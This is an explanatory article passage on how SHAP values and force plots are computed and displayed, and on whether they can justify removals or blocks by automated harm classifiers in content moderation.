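# Can a SHAP Force Plot Justify an Automated Moderation Decision?

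## What would an explanation have to show to justify a harm label?

A harm classifier is a machine learning model that scores how likely a text is to be harmful, whether hateful, threatening or abusive. Social media companies run these models on posts and comments, and AI companies run them on what people type into chatbots. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, is also ChatGPT's hate speech filter (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, *Lost in Moderation*, 2025). Much of the resulting enforcement involves no person. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removes millions of posts and accounts every day, most of them automatically, according to its *How technology detects violations*.

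People whose posts are removed tend to ask why, as do the staff who handle their appeals. One technical answer is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017. SHAP divides a score among the words of the text, and a force plot draws the shares as coloured bars. The plot looks like a list of reasons, but whether it justifies the removal depends on what happens between the score and the removal, and on what a justification has to contain.

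### From text to action

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) built a toxicity classifier by training RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on 20,000 comments from Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments from about 50 news websites. The classifier takes in text as tokens (words and pieces of words) and returns a confidence score between 0 and 1. It scored one jibe at Hillary Clinton high enough to label it "toxic": "'Lady' Hillary sure enjoys looking down on us poor, deplorable masses". The comment is labeled harmless in the dataset. A score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean that 80% of comments with that score are toxic; that is true only if the model is calibrated.

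A platform, unlike an experiment, has to decide what to do with a comment after labeling it. At Meta, one model predicts whether a post is hate speech, and a separate system determines whether to delete it, demote it or send it to human reviewers, according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022). *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024), from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, likewise describes classifiers sorting content to be left up, removed or sent to a person. For a chatbot prompt, the usual counterpart of removal is blocking, which means the user gets a refusal.

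A threshold determines whether a score leads to a label, and people choose it on very different grounds. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) documents that Bluesky, a social network, sends images to a commercial classifier and applies fixed cut-offs to the results. A score of at least 0.96 for self-harm triggers a self-harm label, and a score of at least 0.90 for sexual activity triggers a pornography label. An image that scores 0.95 for self-harm gets no self-harm label under this rule, even if the problem is obvious to a human viewer. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a system for catching low-quality content whose operators set the threshold to keep the rate of missed items within a target. Anything that scores above the threshold goes to a person. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulates a pipeline with no fixed threshold. It ranks tweets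 by hate score and sends moderators as many from the top as they have time to read, so whether a tweet gets reviewed can depend on how busy the day is.

A company can also change its threshold for removing posts overnight. *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, from Tech Policy Press, quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying in January 2025 that the company would tune its filters "to require much higher confidence before taking down content". Such a change can decide whether a post stays up even if the post and the model's internals remain the same.

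Some texts will be mislabeled at any threshold. False positives, which are harmless texts labeled harmful, lead to what Hartmann and colleagues call over-moderation, which limits people's chances to express themselves and join public debate. False negatives, which are harmful texts labeled safe, lead to what they call under-moderation, which leaves users exposed to hate speech. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

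High overall accuracy can hide how often people's posts are wrongly removed. Dhara and Sheth's classifier labeled 3,762 of 4,000 test comments correctly, an accuracy of 94%. It passed 3,566 harmless comments and flagged 196 toxic ones, but it also flagged 118 harmless comments and passed 120 toxic ones. A site that deleted every flagged comment would therefore have been wrong in 118 of 314 deletions, or 38%. The correct labels also depend on a threshold, since Dhara and Sheth counted a comment as toxic when its toxicity score in the dataset was 0.5 or higher.

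### Attributions, for one text and for a whole model

An attribution is the share of a single prediction that a method such as SHAP assigns to one input feature. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invented loan application. The model's base value, its average output over the data, is 0.4. Two recent defaults add 0.3, a low income adds 0.2 and a stable job subtracts 0.1. The risk score is therefore 0.8, and the lender refuses the loan. In a harm classifier, the features are words, and SHAP calculates each word's share by averaging its effect across many partial versions of the text.

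A force plot draws this sum along a horizontal scale. Red bars push the output up from the base value, blue bars push it down, and the point where the two colours meet marks the model's output. Longer bars represent larger attributions.

The lender's threshold appears nowhere in the sum. The attributions account for the 0.8; somebody at the lender decided that 0.8 was too high.

All of this concerns a single case, so it is a local explanation, whereas a global explanation describes how a model behaves across a whole dataset. One common way to get a global explanation from SHAP is to average the absolute value of each feature's attribution across all cases. In the loan example, recent defaults rank first with 0.55, followed by income with 0.35 and job with 0.22. Because this average ignores the sign, a word that raises the score in half the texts and lowers it in the other half can still rank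 near the top. Neither kind of explanation can replace the other. A global ranking might show that a classifier relies heavily on political vocabulary without showing whether that led to the decision against the comment about Clinton, and a plot of that comment doesn't show how many other comments were treated the same way.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two easily confused qualities of an explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people.

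An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. If a developer trains a second model to write explanations by imitating ones that people wrote, its explanations will sound right, but nothing guarantees that they reflect how the classifier reached its score. Hartmann and colleagues found that commercial moderation services often rely on group identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. A faithful plot for such a service would put a long red bar on "black" even in a friendly sentence. The plot would be accurate, but most readers would think the word a terrible reason to label the sentence hate speech.

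An explanation's usefulness doesn't show that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have no connection with how the model made its predictions. Their worst case is a judge who believes a convincing but unfaithful explanation for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

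Nobody can therefore check whether a force plot is faithful just by looking at it, because a long red bar on an insult looks right whether or not the insult drove the score. Testing for faithfulness means intervening on the model or its input, for instance by deleting the highlighted words and running the text again. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect every method to fail such tests somewhere, because an explanation is an approximation and loses information. They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may differ between models, tasks and even single inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this view for a much newer kind of explanation. For moderation, this means that "SHAP is faithful" is too general a claim to rely on. A moderator needs to know how faithful SHAP is for the classifier in use, on texts like the one being judged.

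### Explaining a prediction and justifying a decision

Even a perfectly faithful explanation would not by itself justify a decision. Tajouri and colleagues define an explanation as an account of how a decision came about, and a justification as reasons meant to make the decision acceptable to the person it affects. Telling the loan applicant that her income fell below the threshold explains the refusal, but she may still ask who set the threshold and why. Citing the lender's credit policy and its purpose of keeping people out of debts they cannot afford begins to justify the refusal.

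Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, make a similar distinction using terms from the philosophy of action. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, and a normative reason is what counts in favour of the act. In their example, John gives blood because he wants a convenient test for a disease he thinks he has. His motive explains the donation but does not justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone at risk. In their view, SHAP output provides neither kind of reason. It approximates the model after the fact, so it does not reveal what produced the prediction, and the approximation is a technical procedure that does not reliably track moral considerations. They conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

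They are surely right about normative reasons, since a SHAP value makes no reference to any rule. But they seem too quick to dismiss SHAP as an account of what influenced the model's output. If faithfulness comes in degrees, we can measure how faithful a plot is to a given classifier. Doing without explanation altogether also carries a risk. Tajouri and colleagues describe a company whose software rejects job applicants from outside one affluent neighbourhood, and which defends this as support for the local economy. That reason sounds respectable, and people need some knowledge of what the filter depends on and whom it excludes to see that it may be a cover for discrimination.

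Writers use the word "justification" in different senses. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, reserve it for the question of whether anyone should use the model at all, given the whole population it affects. For a single decision they speak of contestability, which means giving the person enough information to demand that the decision-maker revoke it. A good track record only helps answer whether to use the model. A classifier that is right 94% of the time may be defensible to deploy, even though the comment about Clinton was harmless. Here "justification" also covers single decisions, because a force plot depicts a single decision.

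### Four claims behind the plot

A company that answers "why did you remove my comment?" with a force plot is claiming more than the plot shows. Four claims have to be true for that answer to justify the removal.

1. The software computed the numbers correctly. SHAP values for all but short texts are usually estimates, and they depend on what stands in for a word that the method treats as absent. Anyone with the same model, text and settings should get the same bars, give or take a known margin.
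2. The numbers reflect what the model depended on. This is faithfulness, and correct arithmetic does not guarantee it.
3. The label is right. The comment really is hateful, or toxic, or whatever the label asserts.
4. The action follows from a stated rule. Some policy forbids this kind of content and prescribes removal for it, as opposed to a warning or a lower place in the feed.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. For the Clinton comment, the label could be wrong even if the calculation were exact and the longest bar marked the word that drove the score. In that case, a faithful plot would be evidence against the removal.

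Nothing in a force plot is direct evidence of whether the label is right. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish three decisions about the same case, such as a student whom a school suspects of cheating. The actual decision depends on how the model's estimated probability, p̂, compares with a threshold τ. The epistemically correct decision applies the same threshold to p, the true probability given the same features. The normatively correct decision depends on whether she actually cheated. A force plot breaks down p̂, or a closely related quantity, and does not show how far p̂ is from p, let alone whether she cheated.

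Freiesleben and colleagues examined three methods other than SHAP, including counterfactual explanations, which describe how the output would change if the input were different. They found that even combined with sound human intuitions, these methods show at most that the model errs somewhere near the case, which is weak ground for overturning the decision in that case. The reasoning about p̂ also applies to SHAP, which likewise works from the model's outputs. Moderation has a further difficulty that cheating cases lack, because whether a sneer at a politician is "toxic" depends on a definition that somebody has to write and apply.

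Justifying an action based on a label requires another kind of evidence. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), on what organisations should record about their decisions, uses evidence to explain how a decision arose, and the rule and the authority behind it to explain why it stands. People can contest a rule only if it is written down. Even a correct label may not correspond to a rule. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, 38% of the tweets in the top 0.5% by hate score, averaged across languages, used profane or aggressive language without targeting a protected group. "Offensive" would be an accurate label for such a tweet, but a ban on hate speech would not justify removing it.

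### Who needs the justification

A moderator who reviews flagged posts has to decide whether to uphold each flag, often in seconds. At best, a plot draws the moderator's attention to certain words, which the moderator then reads in context and compares with the policy. The moderator most needs to know whether the label is right, and a plausible but unfaithful plot could do real damage by making a bad flag seem well reasoned. Companies are also changing which cases people see. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a phased move to "AI-first enforcement" in which staff keep the most complex and high-impact decisions, including the final say on appeals against disabled accounts.

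The affected user wants the post back, or at least wants to know what to avoid next time. Huang and Grote call the second aim recourse and distinguish it from contesting a past decision. A force plot can help with recourse. If the longest red bar sat on "deplorable", the commenter could drop the word and try again, though success would not show that the first removal was a mistake. To contest the removal, the user needs to know the rule and why the company thought the comment broke it. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that contesting automated decisions generally requires transparency about the rationale as well as the system. The evidence most likely to win an appeal may also lie outside the text the classifier scored, for example in the comment the user was replying to. Freiesleben and colleagues call this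 neglected overruling evidence, and a plot of the scored words cannot contain it.

An auditor evaluates the system as a whole, so a single force plot is of little use. Huang and Grote describe a division of labour in which experts establish a model's reliability through validation, audits and monitoring, while the public is entitled to assurance that they have done so. Developers and operators therefore bear the burden of showing that the model is reliable, whereas a user who contests a decision has to find the error in it. An auditor may have no access to the model's internals. Hartmann and colleagues audited five commercial services from the outside, using more than five million queries to compare error rates for texts about different groups. With attributions for thousands of texts, an auditor could also look for words that those errors have in common.

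## How are the SHAP values for one text computed?

In the early 1950s the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's earnings among members who contribute different amounts. Each member's share, called the Shapley value, is the change in the group's earnings when that member joins, averaged over every possible order of joining. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied the idea to machine learning. In a harm classifier, the members are the words of a text and the earnings are the classifier's output.

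### The formula

For a text of n words, the SHAP value of word i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The symbol Σ means a sum over every subset S of the text's words other than i, including the empty subset, and |S| is the number of words in S. v(S) is the classifier's output when only the words in S are present, and S ∪ {i} is the same subset with word i added, so the second bracket is the change in output from adding word i. The exclamation marks are factorials, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! = 1.

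The first bracket is a weight equal to the fraction of possible word orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i. In a three-word text, the weight is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each S that contains one of the other two words, and 1/3 when S contains both. The weights add up to 1, so φᵢ is a weighted average.

### Why this formula and not another

Lundberg and Lee considered explanations that approximate the model's output as a base value plus one number per word. Several older methods produce explanations of this form, including LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs for variants of a single text. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations of this form, only Shapley values satisfy three properties at once.

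Local accuracy requires the base value and the words' values to add up to the model's output for the text. Shapley values meet this requirement because adding the words one at a time, in any order, produces changes that sum to the difference between the base value and the full output, and averaging over orders preserves that sum. Missingness requires a word that is not in the text to receive a value of zero. Consistency requires that if the model changes so that a word's effect on the output rises or stays the same, whatever other words are present, the word's value does not fall.

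Game theorists usually derive the Shapley value from four axioms. Efficiency is the same property as local accuracy. Symmetry gives equal values to two words with interchangeable effects, and the null player axiom gives zero to a word that never changes the output. Additivity means that when two models' outputs are added together, each word's value is the sum of its values for the two models.

The proof matters only to the extent that these properties are worth having. Lundberg and Lee tested whether the properties match people's intuitions by asking people to divide credit themselves. In one task, a patient's sickness score was 5 with either fever or cough alone, 2 with both and 0 with neither. When both symptoms are present, SHAP gives each 1 point. In this task and a second one about shared winnings, people's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or another method, DeepLIFT.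 This suggests that people find SHAP's division reasonable, which is evidence of plausibility but not of faithfulness.

The proof also takes for granted some fixed way of making a word absent, since v(S) depends on it.

### A worked example

"How do I kill this process?" is an ordinary question from someone whose program has frozen. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, use an almost identical prompt as an example of a word that is common in unsafe prompts appearing in a harmless one. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that only "kill" and "process" can be absent and that the other four words always stay. An imaginary classifier gives these outputs:

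| Words present | Log-odds of harm | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3 | 0.05 |
| "kill" only | 1 | 0.73 |
| "process" only | −3.5 | 0.03 |
| Both | −2 | 0.12 |

With two words, every weight in the formula is 1/2. Adding "kill" when "process" is absent raises the log-odds by 1 − (−3) = 4. Adding it when "process" is present raises them by −2 − (−3.5) = 1.5. The SHAP value of "kill" is the average of these two increases, +2.75.

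Adding "process" when "kill" is absent changes the log-odds by −3.5 − (−3) = −0.5, and adding it when "kill" is present changes them by −2 − 1 = −3. The SHAP value of "process" is the average of these two changes, −1.75.

The two values sum to 1, the difference between the full output, −2, and the base value, −3. Log-odds x correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which is about 0.12 for −2. With a threshold of 0.5, the label is "safe". The largest SHAP value belongs to "kill" and points towards harm, so someone who looked only at that value would guess the wrong label. It doesn't decide the label because the output starts at −3 and "process" offsets much of what "kill" adds.

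A simpler method is to delete each word from the full prompt and record the change. That gives +1.5 for "kill" and −3 for "process", so "process" looks twice as influential as "kill". These numbers correctly measure each word's effect when all the other words are present. But they sum to −1.5, whereas the two words together raised the log-odds by 1, so they cannot serve as shares of the output.

The example also shows how SHAP handles an interaction. On their own, "kill" adds 4 and "process" subtracts 0.5, which would take the log-odds from −3 to 0.5. The actual output is −2, so the two words together have an extra effect of −2.5. SHAP gives half of it, −1.25, to each word. Most of the −1.75 for "process" therefore comes from its combination with "kill", but a reader can't tell that from the SHAP value alone.

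The SHAP values also depend on whether the model's output is measured in log-odds or probability. The same calculation on probabilities gives about +0.387 for "kill" and −0.315 for "process", which sum to the rise from 0.047 to 0.119. We can't get these numbers by converting 2.75 and −1.75 separately, because how much a given change in log-odds changes the probability depends on the starting point. SHAP's documentation for its Kernel explainer lists a log-odds option, but by default the software computes SHAP values for whatever number the model returns.

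### Making a word absent

Most classifiers cannot process a text in which some words are left unspecified. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's expected output given the words in S, which in principle requires averaging over all the texts that could contain them. Nobody can compute that average for arbitrary sets of words, so software replaces the words outside S with something else.

The SHAP library's text tool replaces an absent token with the tokenizer's mask token, a placeholder, or with "…" if the tokenizer has none. It can collapse a run of absent tokens into a single placeholder. With both words absent, the classifier in the example might receive "How do I … this …?". The tool produces one such text for each subset and does no averaging. The Kernel explainer's approach is more general. It replaces an absent feature with the values that feature takes in a background dataset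 and averages the outputs.

The base value for a text is usually the model's output when every word is masked. SHAP's notebook *Using custom functions and tokenizers* computes it this way for an emotion classifier. For the text "i didnt feel humiliated", the log-odds of sadness start at −1.84 with everything masked. "Humiliated" adds 6.54, "feel" adds 1.22, "i" subtracts 0.20 and "didnt" subtracts 0.09. The total is about 5.63, a probability above 0.99. SHAP therefore attributes almost no reduction in the score to the negation.

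### Why exact values are rarely practical

Each word can be present or absent, so a text of n words has 2ⁿ versions. Running the model once on each version would take 64 calls for the six-word example prompt, if all six words could vary, and 1,048,576 calls for a text of twenty words.

Islam and Surdeanu's mid-sized classifier takes 8.28 milliseconds per prompt on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. Running the versions one at a time, exact values would take about 8 seconds for a text of 10 tokens, 2.4 hours for 20 tokens and more than 100 days for 30. Batching would shorten these times, but the number of versions would still double with each extra token. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, Zia and Malik's 2026 study of how SHAP plots display hate speech in right-to-left languages, describes exact computation as intractable beyond a few tokens. That limit is a little pessimistic for a small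 classifier on fast hardware, but many comments run well past 20 tokens.

Linear models are an exception. Zia and Malik's classifiers use logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score for each word to get the log-odds. Lundberg and Lee show that, if the features are independent, a feature's SHAP value in such a model is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value in this text and its average value. This calculation doesn't require running any partial texts, because the words don't interact. The formula doesn't apply to classifiers built on language models such as RoBERTa, so their SHAP values are usually approximated.

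### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, computes SHAP values by fitting a regression. It uses only the classifier's outputs, so it works on any model.

1. The software chooses a subset of words to keep and masks the others.
2. It runs the classifier on the masked text and records the output.
3. It repeats this for many subsets. A subset that keeps k of the n words gets the weight (n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)], where C(n, k) is the number of subsets of that size.
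4. It fits a linear formula, φ₀ plus the values of the words present, to all the recorded outputs. The fitted values are those with the smallest weighted squared error.

The weights are largest for texts that are almost empty or almost complete. For six words, a subset that keeps one word or five has a weight of 1/6, while a subset that keeps three has a weight of 1/36. The weight is infinite for the empty and complete texts. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the method treats these two as hard constraints, so φ₀ must equal the output with everything masked, and the values must add up to the full output.

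The example shows why this works. The constraints fix φ₀ at −3 and require the two word values to sum to 1. The formula is then fitted to the two partial texts, which have equal weights. "Kill" alone changed the log-odds by 4, so its value should be close to 4. "Process" alone changed them by −0.5, so its value should be close to −0.5, but then "kill" would have to be close to 1.5 for the two to sum to 1. Least squares puts "kill" halfway between 4 and 1.5, which is 2.75 again. The fitted formula is off by 1.25 on each partial text because a sum of separate word values can't reproduce the interaction.

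The regression gives the exact Shapley values when it uses all 2ⁿ subsets of a text's n words. In practice, the software uses a sample of the subsets. By default, SHAP's Kernel explainer makes 2n + 2,048 model calls, which is enough to cover every subset for texts of up to 11 words, but only about 0.2% of the subsets for a 20-word text.

Another default can affect the result even more. Since version 0.47.0, the Kernel explainer has kept only 10 features unless the user changes the setting. In a 40-word comment, at least 30 words will then have a value of zero, so a zero doesn't necessarily mean that a word had no effect on the score. The values of the remaining words must still add up to the full difference.

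### How much the estimates vary

Two runs of Kernel SHAP on the same text can draw different subsets and return different values. *Shapley Values* (2025) confirms a conjecture that the sampling error falls with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the error takes about four times as many model calls. According to *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for Shapley values, adding the complement of every sampled subset significantly reduces the variance.

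In Lundberg and Lee's original experiments with decision trees, Kernel SHAP reached accurate estimates with fewer model calls than an older sampling method. Accurate estimates are harder to get for text. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) explained the outputs of BERT, a language model similar to RoBERTa, for 500 restaurant reviews. They ran each explanation five times, changing only the random seed, and compared how the runs ranked the words.

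| Model calls per review | Rank correlation between runs | Shared words in the top five | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.5 |
| 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33 |
| 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123 |

The rank correlation may overstate the instability, since most words in a review hardly matter and their order is close to arbitrary. But even among the five most important words, two runs agreed on only about half at 2,000 calls, which is close to SHAP's default. Agreement was better on a second dataset of sentence pairs, with 3.19 of the top five words shared on average at 2,000 calls. In both datasets, longer texts gave less stable rankings. Yang and colleagues used Captum, a different explanation library, and tested sentiment and inference models instead of harm classifiers, so the exact figures may not apply to a moderation system. The instability probably would still occur,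 because they trace it to phrases that strongly affect the output but rarely appear intact in a random sample.

In an appeal against a removal, the most prominent word in the plot may therefore depend partly on the random seed. A company can check this by running the explanation several times with different seeds and reporting how much the SHAP values vary. If the top word changes between runs, the company should not tell the user that any one of these words was the reason for the removal.

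More computation is one remedy. Yang and colleagues got a rank correlation of 0.84 by adding words one at a time in 25 random orders, which took about three minutes per review. They also trained a second model to predict the SHAP values directly. It takes less than 50 milliseconds and gives the same answer every time, though that answer can still be wrong.

### The Partition explainer

For text, people often use another SHAP algorithm, the Partition explainer. It is the default SHAP method in ferret, a library for explaining text models, and SHAP's emotion notebook also uses it. It needs fewer model calls because it arranges the tokens in a tree, where neighbouring tokens form small groups that combine into larger ones, up to the whole text. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure step by step for images.

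1. The software splits the text into its two largest groups, A and B, and runs the classifier once with only A present and once with only B.
2. It credits A with the average of two changes, the one from adding A to an empty text and the one from adding A when B is already there. It does the same for B.
3. It splits A in the same way, once with B entirely absent and once with B entirely present, and then splits B with A absent and present.
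4. It continues down the tree until it reaches single tokens or runs out of its allowance of model calls. A group that it has not split shares its credit equally among its tokens.

The results are Owen values, a version of Shapley values for members who belong to groups. The two can differ, but the worked example has only two words, so the tree has one split and the method gives the same +2.75 and −1.75. According to SHAP's documentation, Owen and Shapley values are also equal for linear models.

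For the longer prompt "How do I kill this process on Linux?", the tree might first separate "How do I kill" from "this process on Linux". The exact Shapley value of "kill" averages its effect over 128 combinations of the other seven words. With this tree, the Partition explainer uses only eight, because it keeps or removes "I", "How do" and "this process on Linux" each as a whole. It therefore never tests "kill" with "process" present but "Linux" missing. A tree that grouped "kill this process" together would test different combinations and could give "kill" a different value. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) likewise finds, for images, that the usefulness of Owen values depends critically on how the groups are defined.

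In return, the number of model calls grows roughly with the square of the number of tokens. With a balanced tree, the eight-word prompt takes 44 calls instead of 256, and a 64-token comment takes 2,732 instead of about 18 billion billion. This can still exceed SHAP's default limit, which is 500 calls in an older copy of the library's *_partition.py*. A balanced tree of 32 tokens needs 684.

When calls are limited, that code first splits the groups whose presence changes the output most. This usually makes sense, but it can miss words that cancel each other out. If the software never split "kill" and "process", it would measure only their combined effect, a rise of 1 in the log-odds, and give each word +0.5. Both words would then appear to push mildly towards harm, even though one pushes strongly towards it and the other pushes away. The values would still add up correctly, so checking the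 sum would not reveal the error.

The code uses random numbers only to break ties, so repeated runs should agree. That agreement doesn't show that the groups were well chosen or that the limit was large enough. A better test is to raise the limit or use a different tree and see whether the important values change.

### From pieces of words to whole words

Language models often divide a word into several tokens, so an uncommon insult may receive two or three SHAP values. Islam and Surdeanu computed each word's value for their safety classifiers by adding the values of all tokens that overlap with the word. The word values have the same sum as the token values, and a moderator can read them more easily than values for fragments.

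Adding up a word's token values does not always give the value that the word would have received as a single unit. For example, a two-word threat might raise the log-odds by 3, but only when the whole phrase is intact, and the tokenizer might split the first word in two. All three tokens are equally necessary, so each gets a Shapley value of 1. The first word then gets a total of 2 and the second gets 1, only because the tokenizer split the first word. If the software had treated each word as a unit, both would have received 1.5.

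The Partition explainer avoids this distortion in the example if its tree joins the two pieces to each other before joining either to anything else, because it then credits them as a group. A developer can also define whole words as the features, as SHAP's emotion notebook does with a custom tokenizer. The software then masks or keeps each word whole and has fewer features to vary.

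## What does a force plot show, and what does it leave out?

A force plot shows the SHAP values for one text as arrow-shaped bars along a horizontal scale. For the prompt "How do I kill this process?", the calculation above gave a base value of −3 and SHAP values of +2.75 for "kill" and −1.75 for "process", all in log-odds. The plot of these numbers has four parts.

| Part | Position (log-odds) | Meaning |
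|---|---|---|
| Base value | Tick at −3 | Output with both words masked |
| Red bar, "kill" | −4.75 to −2 | Pushes the output up by 2.75 |
| Output, f(x) | Mark at −2 | Output for the full prompt |
| Blue bar, "process" | −2 to −0.25 | Pushes the output down by 1.75 |

The red bar points right and the blue bar points left. When a sentence has more words, the bars of each colour line up outwards from the output, usually longest first, so two words that are next to each other in the sentence can be far apart in the plot.

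The source code of shapiq, a library that adapted its force plot from SHAP's, lays out the bars from the output, so no bar has to start at the base value and the bars don't trace a path from the base value to the output. In the example, the base value falls inside the red bar. The left end of the plot, −4.75, is the base value plus the blue contribution, and the right end, −0.25, is the base value plus the red one, but the classifier never returned either number. To find how far the words moved the output from the base value, a reader has to subtract the blue length from the red length, which gives 1.

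The output mark is also a sum, since the code adds the SHAP values to the base value it receives, so a wrong base value gives a wrong output. Snowflake's *Force plots* describes a version for the company's data platform in which the base value is 0 unless the user sets it. With that default, the example would end at 1 instead of −2, which implies a probability of 0.73 instead of 0.12. A prompt that the classifier passed would then look harmful. Anyone who relies on a force plot should first check that f(x) matches the score the classifier returned.

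### A warning system for surgery

The design comes from Prescience, a system for operating rooms. *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017 preprint; journal version 2018) describes the model, which estimates the risk that a patient's blood oxygen will fall to 92% or lower within five minutes. Purple bars showed features that pushed the risk estimate to the right, green bars showed those that pushed it to the left, and only the largest bars were labelled. The model used 3,905 features during surgery, so a doctor could not have read a full list. In the paper's example, the risk jumped mainly because the patient was exhaling less gas per breath, and later oxygen readings confirmed the warning.

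A simpler display in the same paper shows the risk as a product of several factors. A normal pulse multiplies the odds of low oxygen by 0.75, a low breath volume by 1.4, a high body mass index by 1.9 and everything else by 1.2. Together they make the odds 2.4 times the typical level. Multiplying odds is the same as adding log-odds, so we can read a harm classifier's bars the same way. "Kill" multiplies the odds of harm by about 16, and "process" divides them by nearly 6.

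Lundberg and colleagues tested Prescience by replaying recorded surgeries to five anaesthesiologists. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the doctors' predictions during surgery scored 0.66 without Prescience and 0.78 with it, while Prescience alone scored 0.81. The doctors saw the predicted risk and the explanation together, so we can't tell from this test how much the explanation contributed.

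The setting also differs from moderation because the anaesthesiologist can check whether the warning was right. An anaesthesiologist who sees a long bar for breath volume can adjust the ventilation and watch the patient's oxygen over the next few minutes, so the plot only has to suggest where to look. After a platform deletes a comment, no later measurement shows whether the comment was hateful.

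### The version with shaded words

For text, the SHAP library can place the force plot above the original passage and shade the words in matching colours. SHAP's *text plot* demonstrates this on film reviews. For one review, the plot starts from a base value of −2.17 and ends at 3.63, which is strongly positive. "But" has the largest bar, at 2.49, ahead of "lovable" at 2.39 and "impressive" at 2.22. Perhaps the classifier learned that reviewers often use "but" to turn from criticism to praise, though the plot is also compatible with several other explanations.

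This version keeps the words in order, which makes it easier to read than bars alone, but it often shades several words as one block. The sentence "Many of the jokes fall flat." has a single value of −0.775 for its seven tokens. In another review, one block covers 157 tokens and has a value of only −0.086. According to SHAP's notebook, the software may not have tested the words inside a block separately. A pale block can therefore mean that the passage hardly mattered, or that strong words inside it cancelled each other out.

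The depth of the colour is relative too. SHAP's documentation lists a setting, cmax, for the largest absolute value in the sample. The software uses it to scale the shading, so the strongest word in a text can look dark red even if its value is tiny. By default the plot also hides the numbers until the reader clicks on a word, so a company that pasted a screenshot into an appeal decision would send the user the colours without the values.

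### Settings that change what a reader sees

SHAP's documentation describes a link option for the force plot that can relabel the axis from log-odds to probabilities. The option changes only the labels, so the bars stay the same length. In the example, the ends of the bars at −4.75 and −0.25 would be labeled about 0.01 and 0.44, and the output would be labeled 0.12.

The red bar for "kill" now runs from 0.01 to 0.12 and the blue bar for "process" from 0.12 to 0.44. A reader who subtracts the labels would wrongly conclude that "process" changed the probability by 0.32 and "kill" by only 0.11, even though the red bar is longer. The SHAP values for the probability, calculated earlier, are +0.387 for "kill" and −0.315 for "process". To plot these values, a developer has to run SHAP on the probability output. The red bar would then start at −0.27, which is impossible for a probability, but this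 is harmless because the ends of the bars are not outputs.

Using the link option on a model that already returns probabilities would be a worse error. The software would treat a probability of 0.12 as log-odds and label it 0.53, so a safe prompt would appear to exceed a threshold of 0.5.

Another setting, the contribution threshold, controls which words are named on the plot and is separate from the threshold that decides the label. By default, a word is named only if its SHAP value exceeds 5% of the sum of all the absolute values, so no plot can name more than 19 words. Suppose a slur adds 3 to the log-odds and 30 ordinary words add 0.2 each. The total is 9 and the cut-off is 0.45, so only the slur is named, even though the other words supplied two thirds of the push towards harm. In shapiq's adapted code, their bars remain visible but are so thin that a busy moderator could easily overlook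 them.

The colours depend on which class the developer chose to explain. Red means that a word raises the plotted output, so in SHAP's film-review example, red marks praise. If a developer plotted the log-odds of "safe" for the example prompt, the base value would be 3 and the output 2. "Kill" would turn blue and "process" would turn red, but the classifier and its decision would stay the same. A classifier with separate scores for insults, threats and sexual content needs a separate plot for each, and the same word can be red in one and blue in another. A caption that names the class would prevent most of this confusion.

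### What is missing from the plot

The plot's scale does not show the threshold for the label. In the example, the prompt passes because its output of −2 is below the threshold of 0 in log-odds (a probability of 0.5). If the operator lowered the threshold to a probability of 0.1, or about −2.2 in log-odds, the system would block the prompt, but the plot would look the same. Readers may also mistake the base value for the threshold. In the example, the output is above the base value and the plot has more red than blue, but the label is "safe". Developers could fix this by drawing a line at the threshold.

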